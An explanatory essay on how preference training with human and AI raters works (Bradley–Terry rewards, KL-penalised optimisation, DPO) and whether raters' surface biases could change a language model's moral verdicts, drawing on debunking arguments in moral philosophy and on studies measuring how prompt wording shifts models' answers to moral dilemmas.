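# Whether Raters' Surface Biases Change a Language Model's Moral Verdicts

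## How ratings train a language model

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write answers one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Their developers train them in several stages, some of which use ratings. A *rater*, either a person or another model standing in for one, reads two or more answers to the same prompt and marks the best. The developer then adjusts the model to give more answers like the ones raters chose.

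When people ask these chatbots moral questions, the reply usually contains a *verdict*: that an act is permissible, wrong or required, or that the user should take one option and not another. Raters see the verdict along with the rest of the answer. A *surface feature* is anything in the answer that could change without changing the verdict, such as length, format, warmth or hedging. A *surface bias* is a rater's tendency to prefer an answer for a feature that has no bearing on whether its moral content is right. (A preference for answers that agree with the user also counts, although agreement concerns content.) Some critics infer that a model's moral judgments lose their justification if such biases helped shape them. This inference assumes that, through training, the biases change which acts the model judges wrong, and not only how it phrases the judgment. Whether they could do so depends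 on how training uses the ratings.

### From predicted text to preferred answers

Training begins with pretraining, in which a network learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of writing. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, compares the result to "a sophisticated autocomplete feature" in its notice on model training. This *base model* makes a poor assistant. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows how Llama 3.1 405B Base continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produced George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order about faith-based organizations, a convention on plant varieties and the weekday on which 2009 began.

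*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) comes next. The developer still trains the model to predict the next word, but only on questions with carefully written answers, so that it learns to reply like an assistant. Tülu 3 405B, which went through this stage and the later ones, answered the same prompt in two sentences, saying that Bush was president and giving the dates of his terms.

The fine-tuned model then generates several answers to one prompt, a rater compares them, and the developer stores the result as *preference data*, pairs of answers with one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Lambert gives two answers that could form such a pair, both to a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. One tells the user to practise the slides, sleep, and stop overthinking it. The other says that this sounds really stressful and suggests one practice run, a point or two to remember,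 and some rest. The advice is much the same. If a rater prefers the second answer, the developer stores that preference without the reason for it.

According to Lambert, supervised fine-tuning pushes the model towards particular words, one token at a time, while preference training teaches it which of two whole answers is better. Preference training therefore suits qualities that people recognize easily but cannot write down as rules. Because the label applies to the whole answer, nothing in the pair shows how much the tone or the verdict influenced the rater's choice.

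### The reward and what training does with it

In the classic recipe the developer now trains a *reward model*, usually a copy of the fine-tuned model with an added layer that outputs a single number, the score of an answer. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. In the notation of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, slightly simplified, it reads:

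$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two answers to it, $r(x,y)$ is the reward, or score, of an answer, $e$ is 2.718…, and the left-hand side is the probability that a rater prefers the first answer to the second. That probability is 50 percent when the scores are equal, about 73 percent when the first answer leads by one point, and about 88 percent when it leads by two. The developer adjusts the reward model to maximize the probability it assigns to the recorded choices.

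Only the differences between scores matter in this formula. Rafailov and colleagues point out that adding the same amount to the scores of all answers to a prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the resulting model, so a score of 4 has no meaning by itself. The formula also puts every answer on a single scale, so a rater who liked an answer for its kindness raises the same score as a rater who liked it for its verdict.

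The last stage is *preference optimization*. The model in training, which the literature calls the *policy*, should now earn high rewards without straying far from where it started. The usual objective is the average reward minus a penalty, where the penalty is a constant β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a *reference policy*, normally the model after SFT. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for answers like those it has seen, and without a brake the policy can collapse into a few high-scoring replies. The policy that does best on this objective has a known form, which *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) writes, with a different letter for β, as a proportionality:

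$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

$\pi^*(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the optimal policy gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the reference policy gives it. The notation exp means $e$ raised to the power in brackets. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so one multiplies each reference probability by its factor and then rescales the results to add up to one. A small β weakens the penalty, so the reward dominates.

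Training of this kind reweights answers that the reference policy could already give, so it cannot produce an answer that previously had zero probability. It can also greatly magnify a mild preference. Suppose raters prefer warm answers to otherwise equal blunt ones 60 percent of the time, which is odds of 1.5 to 1, and the reward model captures this exactly. At β = 1, the optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of a warm answer over a blunt one by 1.5. At β = 0.1, it multiplies them by 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. If the reference policy gave the two answers equally often, the optimal policy would then choose the warm one over the blunt one about 98 percent of the time.

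Real training only approximates this optimum. One common method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), samples answers from the policy, scores them and adjusts the policy towards those that scored well. Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, needs no separate reward model. It rearranges the formula for the optimum so that the policy's own probabilities serve as the reward, then trains the policy directly on the pairs. Each step raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with the largest adjustments where the policy had ranked the two in the wrong order. In theory both methods reach the same optimum, though *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) treats this equivalence as conditional on an implicit assumption. With either method, the policy learns from whatever tends to distinguish chosen answers from rejected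 ones.

Lambert describes preference training as largely a matter of style, but he rejects the idea that everything after pretraining is superficial. His counterexample is reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, which raises scores on a range of reasoning tests. Neither point settles much about whether preference training changes moral verdicts. In mathematics a program can check the answer and reward the correct one, but there is no such check for whether someone should report a friend, so the reward has to come from somebody's judgment.

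### Who does the rating

Much of that judgment still comes from people. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported from leaked documents that OpenAI has hundreds of contractors reading real ChatGPT conversations. They summarize what the user seems to want, then rate and critique a set of replies. Báo Gia Lai's *Hàng trăm người được thuê đánh giá hội thoại trên ChatGPT*, a Vietnamese newspaper's summary of the same reporting, gives the scale as 1 to 7 and mentions criteria against mechanical prose, misplaced emoji and flattery. Cox also quotes a guide for raters that calls for writing that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm", along with understanding the user's intent and giving accurate help, so some of what looks like a surface bias is a contractor following instructions.

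Other raters are specialists. Gold (2026), in *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, describes tens of thousands of experts who work through Mercor, a company that manages such work for AI developers. They grade answers against rubrics they wrote with colleagues in their field. A rubric narrows what a rater may reward, at least in fields where experts agree on what belongs in it. Mercor's jobs pay $105 an hour on average, according to CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs*. A specialist in psychiatry can earn up to $350, and generalists who look for errors in AI search output get $50.

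Some of these human ratings actually come from chatbots. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which can include more than ten thousand people, described colleagues losing the job for handing the work to a chatbot. Another contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, admitted to choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst answer. Random choices pull the estimated preferences towards 50 percent, which weakens the reward without biasing it. Pasting in a chatbot's opinion adds that chatbot's preferences to the ratings, and the effect accumulates if many contractors use similar chatbots.

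Developers also use AI judges on purpose. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) notes that early studies found a language model's rankings to work about as well as human ones on benchmarks, or better, at much lower cost. In Anthropic's version, Constitutional AI, the judge works from written principles. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out those principles and describes itself as having "a crucial role in our training process". Fortune (2026) describes the model using them during training to critique and revise its own responses, so that Anthropic does not rely solely on human feedback. As recently as Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, Anthropic aimed post-training at behavior in line with the constitution's values, according to its Transparency Hub. Anthropic still uses human raters too. Its training notice describes reviewers who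 evaluate several responses per prompt for quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy, and Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes the company as listing data-labeling services and paid contractors among the sources of Claude 4's training data.

An AI judge can also have surface biases. It is typically a chat model trained on earlier ratings, so it may have picked up those raters' preferences. Written principles help only partly, because the judge still interprets words like "harmless" and "wise" according to its training. A single judge also applies the same biases to every pair of answers it rates, whereas a group of contractors would differ among themselves.

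### What a rating is for

Whether a surface bias is a mistake depends on what the rater was supposed to do, which developers seldom specify. Coyne distinguishes three possible roles for the rater.

On the *extension* model, the rater stands in for the designers and answers as they would if they had time. Coyne's clearest case is InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 project, whose researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. They used 75 percent agreement with themselves as a soft cutoff for rejecting raters. Designers can overrule a rating they think is wrong.

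In the *evidence* model, raters provide independent evidence, either about a fact (whether a statement is true or an answer is harmful) or about what a community believes. Coyne puts Anthropic's 2022 work in this category because the company mostly let its crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter them by agreement. In the *authority* model, raters' choices carry weight because of who the raters are. A representative, randomly chosen group acts as a small legislature, and the designers accept its decision whether or not they agree.

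A surface bias is an error in every case only under the evidence model, and only when the question is one of moral fact. The warmth of a paragraph about fraud, for example, is not evidence about fraud. Hiring more raters does not help much. Condorcet's jury theorem, the standard argument for trusting large groups, requires voters' errors to be largely independent, and a taste that most raters share makes their errors correlated.

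Under the extension model, a preference for warmth is an error only if the designers do not share it. By the standard of OpenAI's guide, a rater is right to favour the warmer of two equally good answers but wrong to favour the more flattering one. Under the authority model, a representative panel that prefers warm answers has decided what the tone should be, and there is no independent standard by which that decision could be wrong.

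Coyne recommends extension, perhaps mixed with evidence, for matters of style, arguing that no fact settles them and that developers have a legitimate say in how their products sound. For other matters, he says the choice depends on what kind of standard governs the question. If there is a fact about what one owes a friend who has committed fraud, raters should be giving evidence about it. If reasonable people persistently disagree and nothing independent settles the matter, extension or authority fits better. An argument that surface bias debunks a model's moral judgments therefore relies on the evidence model. Under extension or authority, the objection is instead that designers who asked for a warmer tone, or a panel that chose one, did not thereby choose a different verdict on the fraud. Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions, each with its own raters and instructions,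 whereas a single choice between two whole answers combines them.

### Three answers about a friend's fraud

Suppose a user has discovered that a close friend is stealing from the charity where they both work, and asks whether to report it. Answer A starts with a sentence about how painful the discovery must be, then says the user should report the theft. Answer B says only that the user should report it. Answer C says the user should keep quiet and press the friend to pay the money back. A rater sees A and B and picks A.

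When a rater chooses answer A over answer B and both advise reporting, the choice is evidence about the difference in reward between them. The rater didn't compare either one with C, which advises keeping quiet. Yet preference optimization also multiplies the odds of C against A by exp((r(C) − r(A))/β), and the reward model scores C by generalizing from pairs like A and B. If these were the only answers the model could give, its overall tendency to advise reporting would stay the same only if C's score were one particular value between those of B and A. A real model can give either verdict in many warm and many blunt ways, and the gains and losses might cancel. When raters choose A over B many thousands of times, the model might therefore only learn to say "report it" more kindly, or it might also become more or less likely to advise keeping quiet.

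## The debunking argument and how much influence it needs

A person can lose the justification for a belief without learning that it is false. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, describe someone who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia and then discovers that the belief came from a pill designed to produce it. The belief could still be true by coincidence, but the pill's effect had nothing to do with where the trees come from, so the person should stop relying on the belief until they find better evidence. Philosophers call such information an *undercutting defeater*, because it removes the support for a belief without supporting the opposite one. An argument that relies on an undercutting defeater is a *debunking argument*.

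In the argument about language models, the raters' taste for warm or long answers takes the place of the pill, but the pill is the entire cause of the belief. A model that tells a user to report a friend's theft has also learned from a great deal of writing about theft, charity and friendship. The raters' taste is at most one cause among many, so the argument is incomplete without an account of how large a cause it has to be.

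### The premises

*Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova, 2016) defines an irrelevant influence on a belief as a factor that has influenced the belief but does not bear on its truth. Whether a factor qualifies depends on the belief. A woman's birth in San Francisco does not bear on whether her views about gay rights are true, but it does bear on beliefs about where she was born.

Kumar and May (2019), in *How to Debunk Moral Beliefs*, give the debunking of moral beliefs two premises: the beliefs rest mainly on some process, and that process is defective, typically because it is a poor guide to right and wrong. It helps to give the word "mainly" a premise of its own, and to allow for other support:

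1. A factor F influenced the belief (influence).
2. F has no bearing on whether the belief is true (irrelevance).
3. The influence was large enough to matter (size).
4. The believer has no good independent grounds for the belief (no other support).

If all four hold, the believer should suspend judgment. Nothing follows about whether the belief is false.

The argument doesn't require a language model to have beliefs, because it works equally well for a user who takes the model's verdict as a guide. F is then a surface bias, such as the raters' preference for warmth, and the belief is the user's belief that the friend's theft should be reported to the police or the board. The influence and size premises are empirical, and people can test them only by examining whether, and by how much, rewarding warmth changes a model's verdicts.

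The irrelevance premise is normative, so no experiment could show, for example, that warmth is irrelevant to the ethics of fraud. Kumar and May point out that every debunking argument in ethics needs a normative premise like this one, and that the argument succeeds only to the extent that the premise is more plausible than the beliefs it challenges. Surface features look like an easy case, because people who disagree about nearly everything in ethics can agree that the formatting of an answer has no bearing on whether stealing is wrong.

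A user who reads the model's reasons and finds them convincing has grounds for accepting the verdict that don't depend on how the model was trained. A second chatbot that gives the same verdict adds less support, since its developer may have used similar raters.

### When the history of a belief is a reason to revise it

Vavova starts with the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later realized that philosophers of his generation who studied at Oxford tended to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction (roughly, between sentences true by their meaning alone and sentences whose truth also depends on the world). Those who studied at Harvard tended to reject it, though both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen concluded that in some sense he accepted the distinction because he had gone to Oxford, and this disturbed him.

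Vavova reports that Ronald Dworkin thought it shouldn't have. He argued that either Cohen had good reasons for the distinction or he didn't, and if he did, he could consider his education lucky. Vavova replies that evidence about one's own reliability is still evidence. Someone who learns that a hypnotist made her believe that Portland is the capital of Maine should doubt it, just as she should after reading in an atlas that the capital is Augusta. But Vavova also denies that every irrelevant influence makes a belief irrational, since such influences have affected practically everything anyone believes and almost no rational beliefs would be left. On her account, someone who discovers an irrelevant influence on a belief should revise the belief when the discovery is evidence of error.

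Roger White is more sceptical that the influence itself matters. *You just believe that because* (White 2010) begins by separating the causes of a belief from its grounds. White thinks his friend Tom's baby is a boy because he remembers that the child's name is Owen, and this memory both causes the belief and justifies it. Cohen's attending Oxford, by contrast, could only cause his belief. According to Vavova, White holds that irrelevant influences give reason for doubt only through other things, such as disagreement. On this view, Cohen should be bothered that equally capable people at Harvard think he is wrong. Vavova denies that the problem reduces to disagreement.

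This dispute matters less for a model's verdicts than one might expect. A developer might train two copies of a model, one with raters who like warmth and the other with raters who don't. If the first copy advises a user to report a theft and the second advises silence, White could cite the disagreement as a reason for doubt, and Vavova could cite the fact that at least one copy must be wrong. If both copies advise reporting the theft and one answer is just more kindly worded, the comparison gives the user no new reason for doubt on either view.

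Usually nobody has made the comparison. Yarandi's *On the practical significance of irrelevant factors* describes "gray cases", in which learning of an irrelevant factor is a cause for worry but doesn't justify giving up the belief. On this account, the person has a reason to do something that would settle the worry. A developer who knows that raters like warmth, but not whether this has changed any verdicts, seems to be in this position and has a reason to test whether it has.

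### The debunker's dilemma

Kumar and May argue that attempts to debunk large classes of moral belief face a dilemma. Clearly irrelevant influences tend to be weak, so the size premise fails, while strong influences tend not to be clearly irrelevant. May (2019), in *Précis of Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind*, calls this the Debunker's Dilemma and illustrates it with disgust. Disgust caused by something unrelated to the act is surely irrelevant, but it hardly changes moral beliefs. Disgust at the act itself can have a real effect, but disgust at a corrupt politician, for example, is usually a response to something that matters morally.

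Experimenters have induced *incidental* disgust, which is unrelated to the act being judged, by releasing a foul smell, seating people at a filthy desk, showing them the toilet scene from *Trainspotting*, and hypnotizing them to feel a pang of disgust at the word "take" or "often". *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (Landy and Goodwin, 2015) collected 51 such studies, published and unpublished, with 5,102 participants. Fifty of them tested whether disgust makes people condemn wrongdoing more harshly. The average effect was d = 0.11, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.19, where d is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. Disgust therefore explained about 0.3 percent of the variation in people's judgments. If the judgments follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen disgusted participant would be harsher than a randomly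 chosen control participant about 53 percent of the time.

Landy and Goodwin treat even 0.11 as an upper bound. The published studies gave an effect of 0.17 and the unpublished ones 0.03, and the published figure fell to −0.01 after a correction for studies that seemed to be missing from the literature. Landy and Goodwin also suspect that some of the disgusting materials provoke moral disapproval directly, for example of the drug addict in the film or of an experimenter who can't provide a clean desk. Within the overall average, foul smells and tastes had larger effects than images, and imagined disgust had practically none.

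People can also condemn an act more harshly without changing their verdict on it. In Kumar and May's example, the average rating moves from 5 to 15 on a 100-point scale of wrongness, but both groups consider the act more or less fine. The result in Landy and Goodwin that comes closest to a change of verdict is that disgusted participants rated acts with nothing morally wrong about them as somewhat worse (d = 0.21, interval 0.05 to 0.37). However, that estimate uses only 13 effect sizes, and the unpublished ones showed no significant effect. Mancini (2025), in *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality*, still describes the relationship between disgust and morality as unresolved.

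Framing effects, in which people judge the same case differently because of its wording or the order of presentation, are a closer parallel to surface features. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, estimated how often they change a judgment. In one experiment she uses, by Haidt and Baron, a man selling a car lies to the buyer about a defect. Participants read three versions, in which the buyer is a stranger, an acquaintance or a friend. Of those who read the stranger version first, 88 percent rated lying to a friend as worse than lying to a stranger. Of those who read the versions in the reverse order, 66 percent did. She takes this difference of 22 percentage points as the chance that a participant would have answered differently in the other order.

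Across the statistically significant effects Demaree-Cotton collected, stability (the share of judgments that would have stayed the same) averaged about 80 percent. It was below 70 percent for four of the 30 effects, with a low of 60 percent. She gives reasons to discount all four. Three come from one small study with 25 people per condition, and the other changes the agent from "Jim" to "you", which she thinks could be morally relevant.

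However, each participant saw only one order, so people who would have switched in opposite directions cancel out in the group totals. For the car, the totals are compatible with anywhere from 22 to 46 percent of people changing their answer. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue that designs of this type cannot by themselves accurately measure the extent of framing effects. They tested the same people under both framings for four types of effect and concluded that their results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgments. So the first half of the dilemma looks better supported for disgust than for framing.

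The other half of the argument concerns strong influences. Natural selection has shaped human morality, but Kumar and May observe that it did so largely by giving people concerns about fairness, reciprocity and harm, which most moral theories count as relevant. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2023) found in *Specificity Versus Generality* that people who are easily disgusted tend to be harsher moral judges (r = 0.23, from 72,443 people), a much stronger link than the experiments would suggest. But this correlation doesn't show that disgust produces the harshness. Landy and Goodwin suggest that strict people may notice more of the lapses in hygiene that disgust them, or that political conservatism may contribute to both traits.

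It is unclear how far this carries over to language models. May expects the dilemma to generalize because moral beliefs have many sources, so no single bad source is likely to dominate a large class of them. That generalization is about people, and the experiments behind it last minutes. Preference optimization can apply the same bias throughout training and, with a weak penalty, greatly magnify it. The closest human comparison is probably Cohen's years at Oxford rather than a bad smell in the laboratory. But training might magnify only a preference about tone. The dilemma is a good reason to measure the effect on models' verdicts directly instead of relying on the human numbers.

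### How much influence is enough

To debunk a moral belief, an irrelevant factor must have more than just some causal influence on it. Otherwise debunking would be useless, because it would apply to every moral belief. Demaree-Cotton notes in *Analyzing debunking arguments in moral psychology*, a later commentary on May's book, that innumerable irrelevant factors affect every moral belief, from the believer's health and place of birth to whether a similar problem happened to come up before. The same is true of a model, whose verdicts may depend on the order in which it saw its training documents. If any influence were enough, raters' surface biases would be no more damaging than anything else in a model's history.

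A more demanding threshold requires the verdict to change direction, from "report it" to "keep quiet" or from "wrong" to "permissible". Kumar and May require something like this when they say that framing would have to make people regularly lose a belief or change its content. This threshold also fits users' interest in knowing what they should do. But Andow, in *Reliable but not home free?*, objects that framing can change the strength of a moral intuition while leaving its content fairly stable, and that this alone is a problem for anyone who relies on intuitions as evidence.

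The objection matters in practice for a language model, because the same model can answer the same question differently on different occasions. Suppose it used to advise reporting the theft in 95 answers out of 100 and now does so in 80. Its usual verdict hasn't changed, but 15 more users in every 100 get different advice. On a closer question, a drop from 52 answers to 48 reverses the usual verdict, though only 4 answers in 100 have changed. Kumar and May make a similar observation about the few framing results that cross the middle of the scale, where people were ambivalent to begin with. Checking only whether the usual verdict changed would miss the larger shift and count the smaller one.

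This argument supports counting how many verdicts change, and so setting the threshold at a large share of them. There is no agreed number for "large". Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, the philosopher whose attack on moral intuitions Demaree-Cotton was answering, declined to commit to a cut-off but thought that a 45 percent probability of error was clearly too much. Demaree-Cotton is inclined to think that 80 percent reliability is enough for an initial justification that further evidence could overturn, though she admits that her intuitions about this are not strong. Her figure measures stability rather than accuracy, so a model that gave the same wrong verdict every time would score 100 percent.

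A rater may have several surface biases at once, such as liking length, warmth, agreement and caution. Demaree-Cotton considers whether several frames might act on one judgment at once, which nobody had studied directly when she wrote. If three frames each had an independent 20 percent chance of changing a judgment, the chance that at least one would change it would be about 49 percent. According to her later commentary, May answers that small legitimate influences add up in the same way. Surface biases in ratings are unlikely to be independent, so for models it would be safer to measure their joint effect than to calculate it from their separate effects.

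How the changes are distributed also matters. An average of 20 percent might mean that every judgment has a one-in-five chance of depending on the frame, or that a fifth of people are always affected by the frame and the rest never are. Demaree-Cotton says that existing studies cannot distinguish the two and guesses that the truth lies in between. In a model, the second possibility would be a bias that determines its verdicts on certain kinds of case and has no effect on others. Users could tolerate that more easily, provided somebody identified the affected cases.

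### Are the features really irrelevant?

The irrelevance premise is doubtful for some surface features, such as length. An answer about the friend's theft that mentions the people the charity serves, the colleague who might get the blame and the protections for whistleblowers will be longer than one that mentions only the friendship. Raters who reward length will therefore sometimes reward answers that give more reasons. Because a model writes one token at a time, the considerations it has already written can affect a later verdict. If a model changes its verdict in this way, its tendency to write long answers may have given the new verdict better grounds than the old one had.

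Demaree-Cotton makes the general point with a hypothetical experiment. An experimenter makes a participant angry about something unrelated and then presents a moral problem. The anger makes the problem seem important, so the participant thinks carefully about whether anyone is suffering an injustice and concludes that the act is wrong. In a cheerful mood the same person would have daydreamed about the weekend and decided that it was probably fine. The judgment depends on an irrelevant mood, but it rests on careful thought about injustice, and she considers it justified. On this view a debunker has to show how the influence works, and a large effect alone will not do. (Her earlier estimate relied on the simpler assumption that dependence on an irrelevant factor was enough, and she explicitly takes that back.)

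If the long answers in the preference data happened to favour one side of a question, a model might also learn to take that side without learning any reason for it. This route and the previous one could produce the same change in verdict, but only this one would fit the debunking argument.

A preference for caution is similar. When the arguments on a question are closely balanced, an answer that admits doubt is more accurate than a confident one, so raters who prefer hedged answers are partly rewarding good judgment. If they apply the same preference to a question about theft from a charity, they reward doubt where there is little reason for it. So whether a bias towards caution is irrelevant depends on the mix of questions, and a rater who likes caution everywhere will be right on some of them by luck.

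Kumar and May describe a child whose parent punishes her whenever she makes the parent angry. Making someone angry is not in itself a moral failing, so the process seems insensitive to right and wrong. But if lying, cheating and stealing are what regularly make the parent angry, the child learns something true about morality. Likewise, raters who simply pick the kinder answer could teach a model good verdicts if kindness and good verdicts usually occur together in the answers they see. The normative premise about warmth is secure only for warmth by itself. How well warmth tracks good verdicts in a given set of ratings is an empirical question, and answering it requires some assumptions about which verdicts are good. Debunkers can hardly object to such assumptions, since calling a process unreliable already presupposes some idea of what it should track.

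Holding that moral facts depend on people's attitudes probably doesn't avoid the debunking argument. Dale and Saad discuss this reply to evolutionary debunking arguments and compare morality with etiquette, which nobody can debunk by tracing the history of our attitudes, because those attitudes determine what etiquette requires. But even if attitudes also determined the ethics of fraud, the relevant ones would presumably be attitudes to fraud, not to the length of a text about it.

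The dilemma may well arise again among surface features. Raters' liking for emoji is about as irrelevant as a bias can be, and it probably changes few verdicts. Their liking for long answers seems more likely to change verdicts, partly because longer answers tend to include more considerations.

### One verdict or the whole source

Kumar and May object to sweeping debunking arguments but think that narrow ones can succeed. They prefer to look for similar cases that people treat differently for no good reason. May's example is that most people might condemn harm to pets but not factory farming, mainly because pets are cute. To apply this method to a model, a researcher would need two cases that are alike in every morally relevant respect, where the model condemns one act and excuses the other because of a surface bias. At least one of those verdicts must be wrong, but the inconsistency doesn't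 show which, so a user should trust neither without further argument. Such a finding wouldn't give the user a reason to doubt the model's verdict on torture.

The conclusion extends to everything the model says about morality only if the bias changes verdicts across many kinds of case, or works by a mechanism that clearly operates in all of them. The human evidence suggests that such a broad effect is unlikely. Demaree-Cotton notes that framing studies mostly use strange dilemmas with no obvious answer, and that framing effects outside ethics shrink or disappear where people hold strong attitudes. She expects everyday moral judgments to be more stable, though she says this needs testing. If models resemble people in this respect, surface biases would first change their verdicts on difficult questions, where people have most reason to want advice.

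Dale and Saad make the same distinction between local and global arguments in their work on value alignment, the problem of giving AI systems appropriate values. They consider arguments that natural selection shaped human values without tracking moral truth. If such an argument debunked all our values, developers would have nothing to align a system with. Telling the system to follow whatever moral theory is true would not help, because the decision to do so would itself rest on one of the debunked values. Dale and Saad regard such global arguments as the clearest threat to alignment but arguably the least plausible, since it may be more reasonable to reject the argument than to overhaul so many beliefs at once. A local argument can still cause problems, for example by undermining our belief in the special moral status of humans and so leaving it unclear how to weigh human interests against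 those of AIs.

The argument from surface bias concerns a later stage, when a model is trained on people's choices between answers. Even if people's values are entirely sound, this training might give the model different ones. Dale and Saad ask whether each debunking argument leaves room to correct the values it challenges. This one leaves plenty, at least in principle, because a developer can collect new ratings of answers with matched tone and length and train the model again, whereas nobody can rerun human evolution. If retraining failed, the developer could still use two of the fallbacks they list, aligning the system with values the argument doesn't apply to or using it only where the debunked values make no difference.

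They also distinguish arguments by how serious an error each implies. Values that are wrong in morally momentous ways could lead to catastrophe, while values that are only slightly off might still produce tolerable results. The share of verdicts that a bias changes does not measure how serious the error is. A bias that altered 20 percent of a model's verdicts about white lies and late replies might do less harm than one that altered 2 percent of its verdicts about fraud.

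## Telling a changed moral verdict from a changed way of answering

To count the verdicts that a surface bias has changed, researchers must infer them from a model's answers, and the way they ask can affect the result. Suppose a developer asks a model whether it approves of reporting a friend who steals from a charity, and tells it to answer "yes" or "no". Before preference optimization the model says "yes" 90 times in 100, and afterwards 70 times. Its verdict has changed only if it is now less inclined to advise reporting. But it could instead have become less likely to produce the word "yes", or more likely to pick whichever option comes last in the prompt. It might also have started to reply that the matter is complicated, an answer that many scoring programs discard.

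### How new labels reversed a model's preferences

In the Moral Machine experiment, a self-driving car's brakes fail and participants choose between two outcomes that differ in who survives. In 2024 Takemoto gave a text version to several language models and reported preferences that often matched people's, such as sparing humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated the study on 50,000 scenarios with LLaMa2-7B-chat, a small chat model from Meta, and got practically the same results as Takemoto had for that model. When they changed the labels of the two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", almost all of the model's measured preferences reversed.

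With the new labels, the model nearly always chose "(B)" or gave no usable answer. A model that always picks the same label should show no preferences, so Oh and Demberg checked the scenarios and found that Takemoto's program had distributed the victims unevenly between the two options. When a larger group faced a smaller one, for example, the first option spared the larger group about 75 percent of the time. A model that always picked the first option would therefore seem to prefer saving more lives, and always picking the second would suggest the opposite preference, even if the model ignored who was in the road.

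After balancing the scenarios, the study tested eight versions of the prompt, each with both kinds of label, for 16 forms in total. The changes were trivial, such as a different separator between sections or a question mark at the end of the instruction. Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model in this part of the study, gave the same answer in all 16 forms for only 12.6 percent of scenarios, and the smaller models did so for 1.3 percent or less. But this standard is strict. A model with a 90 percent chance of giving its usual answer in each form, independently of the others, would meet it for only about 19 percent of scenarios.

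Scenarios in which the two groups differed in just one respect are more informative. Oh and Demberg compared three forms of these at a time and counted a scenario as flipped unless all three answers agreed, so guessing would flip 75 percent. Llama 3.1 70B's answers flipped in 16 percent of choices between humans and pets, 22 percent of those between more and fewer lives, and 70 percent of those between men and women. A model with no preference between saving men and saving women has no verdict to keep stable, so its answer would depend on the wording. The 70 percent rate therefore need not support Oh and Demberg's conclusion that the models cannot reason reliably about moral dilemmas. When one option killed people and the other killed nobody, the same model also chose correctly 99 percent of the time with the "Case" labels and 94 percent with the letters.

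LLaMa2-7B-chat gave no usable answer to about a fifth of the original prompts, often because it declined to choose between two deaths. The researchers excluded these replies when they calculated its preferences. To stop it from declining, they told it never to start a reply with "I". With this instruction and the letter labels, every usable answer was "(B)". Forcing a hesitant model to choose may therefore reveal a preference for a label rather than a moral verdict.

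These models date from 2023 and 2024. Newer ones make fewer such errors on clear-cut cases, but Huang (2026) found in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* that the form of the question still affects their answers to dilemmas. Huang also developed a way to measure this effect.

### Separating the stance from the response

Huang put 20 established dilemmas to ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. The dilemmas cover topics such as sacrificing one person to save others, redistributing money and assisted dying. In each, one course of action follows a simple comparison of costs and benefits and the other follows a moral rule. Some of the models can write out reasoning before they answer, and counting each reasoning setting separately gave 23 configurations. The main results use 18 of the dilemmas because some providers' systems refused to answer two about a vet. The study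 used 1.35 million requests, each sent without memory of the others. This makes each measurement precise, but the confidence intervals are still based on at most 18 dilemmas.

The first measure in the battery, which Huang calls the *graded ruler*, uses ratings instead of yes-or-no answers. The model rates how acceptable a course of action is and, in separate requests, rates the alternative. The question has 24 versions, which vary the scale (0 to 10 or 0 to 100), which end means "acceptable", the wording (whether the act is acceptable, is right, or should be done) and the course being rated. Huang converts each rating to a number between 0 and 1 and subtracts the average for the alternative from the average for the course. The difference, written θ, is the model's stance on the ruler and can range from −1 to 1. For example, a model that rated reporting the friend at 0.8 and keeping quiet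 at 0.3 would have a stance of 0.5. Across equivalent versions of the question, the stance typically varied by about 0.14.

Next come *flip pairs*, two questions that pose the same decision but differ in one feature of the response. For the friend's theft, one question could be "Do you approve of reporting?" and the other "Do you oppose reporting?" Let $p_+$ be the probability that the model supports reporting when support requires the answer "yes", and $p_-$ the probability that it supports reporting when support requires "no". Huang then defines

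$$z = p_+ + p_- - 1, \qquad b = p_+ - p_-$$

where $z$ estimates the stance and $b$ the response bias, here a pull towards "yes". If $p_+ = 0.9$ and $p_- = 0.5$, the model says that it approves of reporting 90 percent of the time, and half the time it also says that it opposes reporting. Both $z$ and $b$ are then 0.4, so the model leans towards reporting and also leans towards "yes".

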